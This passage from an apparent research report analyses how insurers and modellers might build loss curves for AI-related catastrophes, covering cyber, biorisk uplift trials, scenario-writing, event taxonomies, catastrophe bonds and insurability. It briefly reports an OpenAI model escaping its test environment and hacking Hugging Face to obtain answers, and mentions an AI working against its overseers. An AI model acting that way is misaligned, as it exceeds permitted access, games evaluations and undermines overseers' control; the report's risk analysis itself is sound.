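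The larger difficulty for catastrophe modelling is that these models produce an average rather than an EP curve. An extra $44 million a year could mean 44 more $1 million incidents a year or one more $4.4 billion event per century. Only the larger event could trigger a cyber catastrophe bond. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the tail separately, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss. They also left out any response by defenders because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.

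### How much of pandemic risk could AI affect?

AI could plausibly help with most kinds of cyberattack. For pandemics, the AI-affected share is barely known because it depends on accidents and attacks, which Madhav and colleagues' event set omits. The set contains only natural outbreaks, and helping someone make a virus would not change their rates. AI could, however, move the whole curve to the left by speeding up vaccine development.

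To fill this gap, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 successful general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

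These forecasts can be added to the curve for natural epidemics. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a natural epidemic with more than 220 million deaths at 0.1%, and their figures imply a chance of between 5% and 10% for one with more than 100,000 deaths. The last row below also uses an illustrative assumption that one in ten human-caused epidemics would kill more than 220 million people.

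| | Baseline forecast | If AI matches the virologists | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 400% |
| All causes, over 100,000 deaths | 5.3% to 10.3% | 6.5% to 11.5% | 12% to 23% |
| All causes, over 220 million deaths | 0.13% | 0.25% | 92% |

The same fivefold rise in human-caused epidemics nearly doubles one part of the curve but barely changes another. If only one in 1,000 human-caused epidemics were so deadly, the increase in the last row would be about 1%, and nobody has the data to choose between these assumptions.

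The 0.3% is an overall forecast for 2028, not a true "without AI" figure, so it already includes some chance that AI would reach the virologists' level. Someone who gave that a 10% chance would have to put the risk at about 0.17% if it didn't happen, to be consistent with the 0.3% and 1.5% figures. Part of the rise to 1.5% may also reflect what such a result would imply about AI progress in general, rather than the effect of that one skill.

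OpenAI's o3 model met this condition by April 2025, when it matched a team of top virologists, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the forecasts now put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. They also suggest that safeguards matter about as much as capabilities. The median forecast is 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but it falls to 0.4% if AI companies also prevent people from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

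### From a laboratory trial to a yearly rate

An AI model's high score on a virology test does not show that a beginner using it can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with this work. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. About half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

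Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have seriously hindered people or substantially helped them. Experts and forecasters had expected success rates of 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

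The researchers combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. With it, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks (range 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish.

A modeller could use this result by writing the rate of successful attacks by novices as

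rate = attempts per year × chance of completing the laboratory work × chance that every other step succeeds

The trial provides evidence only about the second factor. Participants did not have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, and no trial could measure how many more people would try if they thought AI would help them.

The modeller also needs to know how much of the risk comes from novices. Forecasters have indirectly given an answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Putting m = 5 into the formula for the total rate gives

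1 + s(5 − 1) = 2

so s is 25%. On this reading, novices' laboratory skill limits about a quarter of the risk. An uplift of 1.32 would then increase the total by 8%, from 0.3% a year to 0.32%, with a range from 0.28% to 0.40%. That is far below the 1.5% that experts associated with success on the virology test.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of evidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Using 4.16 as m would raise the yearly risk to 0.54%. But accuracy on written problems is not the same as success in a laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for the evaluation organisation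 METR (2026) that the gap between test scores and practical ability was the reason for running the trial.

An important part of the trial's results is already out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In the original results for one task, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so their success rate at the practical step was as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

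Wrong advice from AI models caused some of these failures, and the analysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who started the task had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, the estimate is a good reason not to apply an uplift of 1.32 to current models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also has no data on trained biologists, who might gain more or less than novices.

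### When attackers and AI change within the year

All these estimates may become outdated before an insurance policy ends. Insurers usually set cyber prices for 12 months. Ransomware claims grew throughout 2019, but according to CyberCube, insurers acknowledged the full effect only when they saw their annual results in early 2020. A new AI model could change the risk just as quickly, and attackers will look for whatever the model does best.

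One reply is that a modeller can include the change in the curve. Suppose the rate of large events is 0.02 a year, and there is a 30% chance that a powerful hacking model will leak and triple the rate from then on. If the leak comes halfway through the year on average, the expected number of events is

0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.026

which shortens the return period from 50 years to about 38. The 30% is a guess, but leaving the leak out amounts to guessing 0%.

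Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the risk at several levels of AI capability, including levels that no system had reached. When a better model appears, a user can look up its test scores and use the matching estimate without interviewing experts again. This works only until AI solves every task in the tests, because the scores can't rise after that.

Annual repricing also limits how long an insurer can charge the wrong price. Guy Carpenter notes that attacks tend to come in waves, because defenders eventually learn to stop a new method, and it expects AI to make the waves shorter. That helps insurers with one-year policies more than investors in catastrophe bonds. Buyers of Beazley's PoleStar bond, for example, accepted a price based on 2025 estimates for covering losses up to the end of 2028. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights is even less able to correct a mistake,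 because it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

Adaptation can also make a total too high. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, some criminals will switch to it from phishing. An analyst who estimates the increase for each kind of attack separately, assuming that the number of criminals carrying out the other kinds stays the same, will count some criminals twice. Other criminals will invent new kinds of attack. The method will miss these because it multiplies a baseline rate, and theirs is zero.

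## Building loss curves for AI harms that have no history

For harms that have never happened, Carpenter and colleagues propose a method they call dark speculation. Writers invent detailed AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Over many rounds, this produces the list of events, rates and losses that a catastrophe model needs.

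### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into three groups. Observed events have happened at least once. Imagined events have never happened, but somebody has described them in enough detail for others to estimate their likelihood and cost. Unimagined events are those nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues assume that people forget nothing, so an event can move from unimagined to imagined to observed but never back.

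Analysts who use only observed events risk assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. The record for AI is only a few years long.

The method has a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers a precise description of an invented attack and asks what their policies would pay. Insurers can evidently estimate losses from an event that has never happened, but the exercise is little evidence that they can also estimate how often one would occur, because the Treasury mainly asks about losses.

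### Why the writers do not set the probabilities

In each round, an agency writes one narrative. The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit. The narrative lists the people, AI systems and natural forces involved in an event, what each does, and in what order. Underwriters then estimate the event's yearly rate and loss. The agency combines their figures with estimates for observed events, publishes the narrative and the new total, and starts another round.

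A good narrative also has a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster or reduced it. Underwriters can then estimate the loss with and without that action. Suppose a two-week failure of an AI service has a rate of 0.005 a year and would cost $40 billion, or $10 billion if its customers had working backups. The backups would save 0.005 × $30 billion, or $150 million a year on average, which an assessor can compare with their cost.

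Writing a vivid story and judging its probability are different skills, and someone who has spent a month on a story may come to believe it. Underwriters who did not help write it can more easily give it a rate close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the method to calm some fears as well as raise others. They concede that it can fail if the underwriters are anxious too. A single inflated estimate could then push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban a technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

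### From narratives to a loss curve

The mathematics treats each category of risk as a jump process. After t years, the running total of gains and losses in one category is

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Here αt is a steady trend, and σw(t) is a small, continual random fluctuation (Brownian motion). N is the number of catastrophes so far, which arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ. Each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, with average ξ.

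Dark speculation estimates only the jumps. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out the other two terms, so the total excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as a loss of trust in the news, no matter how large that harm becomes.

X(t) belongs to a class called Lévy processes, and the sum of independent Lévy processes is another one. This lets the agency add up categories as different as power cuts and epidemics, provided that it measures them in the same unit. The estimate of total risk is

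expected yearly loss = Σ λξ (observed categories) + Σ λξ (imagined categories)

The authors call this the process-knowable risk estimate, because it covers everything that the process can bring to light. Unimagined events stay outside it.

An invented example has one observed category and two imagined ones:

| Category | Yearly rate | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outages of AI services (observed) | 0.5 | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
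| Long failure of a leading AI model (imagined) | 0.01 | $30 billion | $0.3 billion |
| AI agents disrupt the payments system (imagined) | 0.002 | $250 billion | $0.5 billion |

The total is $1 billion a year. An analyst who uses only history gets $0.2 billion. Most analysts do some casual imagining, so the model gives them a probability π of noticing each imagined risk. Their average error, compared with the full estimate, is

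(π − 1) × Σ λξ (imagined categories)

If π is 25%, this is −0.75 × $0.8 billion, or −$0.6 billion, and the analyst's estimate is $0.4 billion. If casual observers improve over time, π rises and formal speculation adds less, so its benefits are greatest in the early years.

The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. If every event in a category costs the same, the variance of a year's loss is the sum of λξ² over the categories. The standard deviation is about $0.3 billion with the observed category alone and $11.6 billion with all three.

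Carpenter and colleagues work with averages and variances, but their table is also a small event set, so it can be used to draw an EP curve. The two imagined events have a combined rate of 0.012 per year, so the yearly chance of a loss above $20 billion is about 1.2%. The 1-in-200 PML for a single event is $30 billion. Based on history alone, the chance of a loss above $20 billion would be zero and the PML would be $0.4 billion.

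### Where the estimate can go wrong

The proof that history-only analysts underestimate the risk compares their estimate with the method's own estimate, not with the true risk. The result holds for the true risk only if the underwriters have no overall bias, and the paper assumes that errors in the loss estimates average out to zero. If the underwriters put the rates of both imagined events five times too high, the true expected loss is $0.36 billion a year, and the history-only figure of $0.2 billion is closer to it than the $1 billion from dark speculation. Forecasters made an error of about this size in the laboratory trial, where they overestimated the success rate of beginners with AI about fivefold.

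The formulas also leave it unclear how to combine several narratives about one category. One formula adds them, and the next divides the sum by the number of rounds. Adding is right if the narratives describe different events, but repeated attempts to describe the same event should be averaged. With ten narratives, the choice changes the category's expected loss tenfold.

Carpenter and colleagues plausibly expect richer narratives to make the underwriters' loss estimates more precise, but every added detail also makes the exact story less likely. An attack at a specific place on a specific date has almost no chance of happening as written, so underwriters would have to estimate the rate of a class of similar events instead. The agency would then have to make sure the classes don't overlap, or it would count some disasters twice.

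The assumption about heavy tails may matter most. The model requires a finite average loss, and its proofs use a moment-generating function, which does not exist for a power law without a cap. But some published estimates for cyber losses imply an infinite average. If underwriters impose a cap, the average depends largely on where they set it. If the payments disaster in the example could cost $2.5 trillion instead of $250 billion, the expected loss rises from $1 billion to $5.5 billion a year. The chance of a loss above $20 billion stays at 1.2%, so for this kind of risk a few points on the curve are more reliable than the average.

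Carpenter and colleagues also note that real attacks can come in bursts and that damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets, which makes the worst years worse than the model implies. They warn that publishing the narratives could give ideas to criminals. It could also help an AI system working against its overseers, which might then choose a course of action that no human had described. They therefore suggest keeping some narratives secret, even though publication is a step in their procedure.

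However many rounds of scenarios people write, they can't tell how much they have failed to imagine, and after a hundred scenarios they may wrongly feel that they have thought of everything. Counting the incidents that no scenario anticipated would help a little. If 3 of the next 20 serious AI incidents matched no earlier scenario, roughly 15% of incidents would be of kinds that nobody had foreseen. The count would not show how large the losses from those kinds could be.

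Nobody has yet run the whole procedure for AI. Carpenter and colleagues say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useless.

### CyberCube's six families of AI events

Writers need some way to check that their stories cover the field. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, offer a list that could serve. They work at CyberCube, whose cyber catalogue describes each event by its attacker, its method, the shared technology that spreads it and its impact. They found that AI strains this scheme, because an AI system can cause a loss with no attacker and no malfunction. Their alternative has six families:

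| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a company builds or trains a model breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | A person relies on bad information from AI | Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with invented citations |
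| Automated decision failure | The AI system itself makes a bad decision | An Air Canada chatbot offered a refund that did not exist |
| Physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, with a $243 million verdict |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or trick it | A video call with faked colleagues cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
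| Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI model or service that many companies use fails or disappears | Anthropic's Fable 5 model went offline three days after its release in June 2026, under pressure from the US government |

This supplies headings for the event set but no events with rates. Laux and colleagues map the AI supply chain through which an event could spread. Their map has eight layers, from the machines that make chips to the applications that companies use. They expect the layers closest to customers to cause the most accumulation, but they don't estimate what share of companies any failure would hit.

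They acknowledge gaps in the exposure data. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but it can't easily show whether staff use it to edit emails or to approve payments. Questionnaires go out of date quickly, and even honest answers are likely to be incomplete.

Vulnerability, the loss per company, is left blank. Policy terms are set out in a grid of the six families against 11 types of insurance. In each square, an insurer marks whether its policies cover the loss, exclude it or leave it unclear. An insurer that completed all 66 squares would know where claims could arise, but it couldn't plot any point on a loss curve.

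Most of the example incidents hit one company or one person, so they help to estimate the size of an ordinary claim but are nearly useless for estimating accumulation. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is more relevant to accumulation because it affected every user at once. It involved neither an attack nor a technical fault, so modellers who had listed only hacks and outages would have missed it.

The families can also overlap. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find the answers. Laux and colleagues classify this as automated decision failure, but for Hugging Face it was a cyberattack. A modeller who included a rate for "AI agent hacks another company" in both families would count it twice.

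### Would the price of an AI catastrophe bond reveal the risk?

Analysts could try to infer a probability from a market price instead of asking underwriters for one. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds to cover extreme harms for which they might be liable. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer companies would pay less.

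The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty:

2% + 4 × 2% = 10%

2% + 6 × 2% = 14%

If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral ($50 million / 0.14 to $50 million / 0.10). AI Frontiers describes this as a floor for a market that could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

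These coupons are five to seven times the expected loss, close to the multiples on Beazley's cyber bond. That makes the price believable, but it isn't evidence for the 2%, which is an input. A modelling company calculated the expected loss on Beazley's bond from an event set. Nobody has an event set for AI catastrophes, so investors would have much less to base a price on.

A simple formula shows what they would be pricing:

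spread = p × w + c

Here p is the yearly chance of losing the whole investment. The weight w is how much investors mind losing a dollar in that event, compared with losing one at an ordinary time. The charge c covers everything else, such as novelty and the difficulty of selling the bond. Very different probabilities fit the same 12% spread:

| Chance of loss (p) | Weight (w) | Other charges (c) | Spread |
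|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 2% | 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 6% | 1.5 | 3% | 12% |

The weight would probably be well above 1, because an AI catastrophe would also push down the technology shares that most large investors own. AI Frontiers acknowledges this and suggests that investors could buy the bonds while betting against those shares. This hedge would lower the weight but lose money whenever the shares rose, and investors would want compensation for that.

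The weight falls towards zero for the very worst outcomes. An investor who expects a catastrophe to kill them or make money worthless has no reason to charge for the risk of losing the bond's principal in that catastrophe. A low spread could therefore mean that investors think extinction is unlikely, or only that they can't be paid for bearing the risk.

The price also reflects the chance of a payout, which differs from the chance of a catastrophe. AI Frontiers considers three triggers: damages that a court awards, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, and total AI losses across the industry. A court could take years, and insurers would argue over which losses count as AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds no accepted measurable trigger, since an outage or the withdrawal of a model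 may not match insurers' losses. The World Bank's pandemic bonds could rely on published death counts, but they still paid nothing for Congo's Ebola epidemic.

A 2% chance of a payout could come from a 3% chance of catastrophe with a trigger that works 60% of the time, plus a 0.2% chance of a false alarm. It could also come from a 0.5% chance of catastrophe with a trigger that works 90% of the time, plus a 1.55% chance of a false alarm. Investors' losses stop growing once the total loss passes $500 million, so the price doesn't show whether a catastrophe would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion.

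AI Frontiers argues that even unsold bonds would be informative, because they would signal a higher risk than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also decline to buy because they distrust the trigger or already own too many technology shares. If no developer offers a bond, that is even weaker evidence of high risk, since few sponsors sold cyber bonds in 2026, apparently because reinsurance was cheap.

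Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also doubt that the risk can be learned from bond prices in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A price can combine only what investors know, and AI developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Somebody also still has to carry out an expensive assessment before a bond can go on sale.

Comparing the spreads on different developers' bonds might work better than reading one price. If two developers' bonds had the same trigger and terms but traded at spreads of 12% and 9%, most of the charges in c would cancel out, and the gap would suggest that investors thought the first developer riskier. The comparison has to use the bonds' trading prices, because the coupons would partly reflect the safety index instead of investors' own views.

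### Losses that people can measure but insurers will not cover

Leung and colleagues judge AI risks by six conditions for insurability, adapted from a standard 1982 list. The risks they assess include dependence on one AI model and model drift, which is the gradual decline in a system's accuracy as the world grows less like its training data.

| Condition | Model drift | Many companies depend on one AI model |
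|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Yes |
| Insurers can assess probability and severity | Yes | Partly |
| Losses are independent | Yes | No |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes | No |
| Buyers can afford the premium | Yes | No |
| The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose | Yes | Yes |

Shared dependence fails three conditions, but people can still measure the harm. AI companies publish records of their outages, and a customer can switch off its AI service for a day and see what breaks.

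Suppose the records imply that a leading service fails for a full day once in 20 years. Tests at a sample of customers show an average loss of $300,000, and 50,000 companies depend on the service. The total loss would be $15 billion, with a yearly chance of about 5%, which gives the assessor a well-supported point on the loss curve. Because all the companies would claim on the same day, an insurer with $2 billion to pay claims could fully cover only about 6,700 of them.

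AI applications do depend on a few model providers, though perhaps less completely than the example implies. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of the market for the models behind AI applications, but that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps if one provider fails and the others can handle the sudden extra demand, but not if all the models share a flaw or a court ruling makes every company using AI agents liable for more.

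Insurers now handle these risks by excluding large failures of AI providers and limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. Leung and colleagues examined public material on 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covers losses that accumulate across insurers when an AI model fails.

Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could bear an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but that much larger ones would be nearly uninsurable. Size alone can't explain the limit, because hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria cost insurers about $92 billion in 2017. Insurers had collected property premiums for decades before those storms and had models they trusted, whereas an AI loss of the same size would fall on companies that had mostly never charged for it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells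 AI insurance and would gain from a larger market, so the team's optimism that policies could reach billions of dollars by 2030 deserves more caution than their account of the limits.

Industry pools and governments can cover losses that are too large for private insurers. In the US system for nuclear accidents, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government is the backstop beyond that. A government that wanted to charge AI developers for similar protection would need a loss curve even more than a private insurer does, because it can't refuse to cover the largest risks.

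Lack of insurance can also increase the loss. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and damaged property made up $56 billion. They attribute most of the rest to fear, made worse when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government intervened. They warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce output by several trillion dollars in the same way. If so, a curve for economic losses from AI has to include an assumption about how insurers would respond to a disaster.

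### Losses that insurers cover but can hardly measure

Model drift meets all six conditions, and Leung and colleagues found seven insurance products that publicly claim to cover it. In a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026, they found no cases of drift. Three products claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident.

Drift may still cause losses despite the missing cases, since a fraud detector that gets slightly worse each month rarely makes the news. Munich Re has insured drift since 2018 and may have useful private records. But no insurer has published a claims history for any of the AI insurance products in the study, so outsiders have no data to build a loss curve for drift, the risk that insurers seem most willing to cover.

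Insurers can cover drift because they can write a contract in which the seller of an AI system promises a certain accuracy and the insurer backs that promise up to a limit. With enough small contracts and low limits, an insurer can survive being badly wrong about how often losses occur. The "yes" for assessability in the table is also generous, since Leung and colleagues say elsewhere that severity is "at least partially assessable" for such risks. They treat price quotes from several insurers as a sign that pricing is feasible, but an insurer can quote a price without a good estimate.

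Insurers usually enter a new market by deliberately selling limited cover without much modelling, then using claims to work out the right price (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Some may charge too little at first to collect data faster than their competitors. This is sensible for frequent small losses, but an insurer learns almost nothing this way about a catastrophe that would happen once in a century.

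Whether a risk is insurable also depends on how willing insurers are to take it on. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would cover an AI developer's catastrophic risks if the law required developers to buy the cover. Trout expects them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, so AI cover would be at least 12 times as expensive. The bond proposal has a higher price still, at 10% to 14%, and would give each of the five developers only $70 million to $100 million of cover, though none of these figures comes from a loss curve.

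Trout also reviews how well insurers have priced catastrophes, and concludes that they do fairly well with dangers they have recognised, even when data are scarce. The main examples are nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths. Dangers they had not recognised, such as terrorism in 2001, led to ruinous losses and sudden withdrawals of cover. This is the best historical support for dark speculation, since merely listing a danger seems to improve how insurers handle it.

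Life insurers had priced pandemics for years and coped with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers suffered heavy losses. The industry had expected that a pandemic could happen, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen that governments would close shops and restaurants for months, or that courts in some countries would make insurers pay for the closures. An AI catastrophe scenario that ends when the computers come back on could likewise miss the largest part of the loss, which may come from how governments and courts respond.
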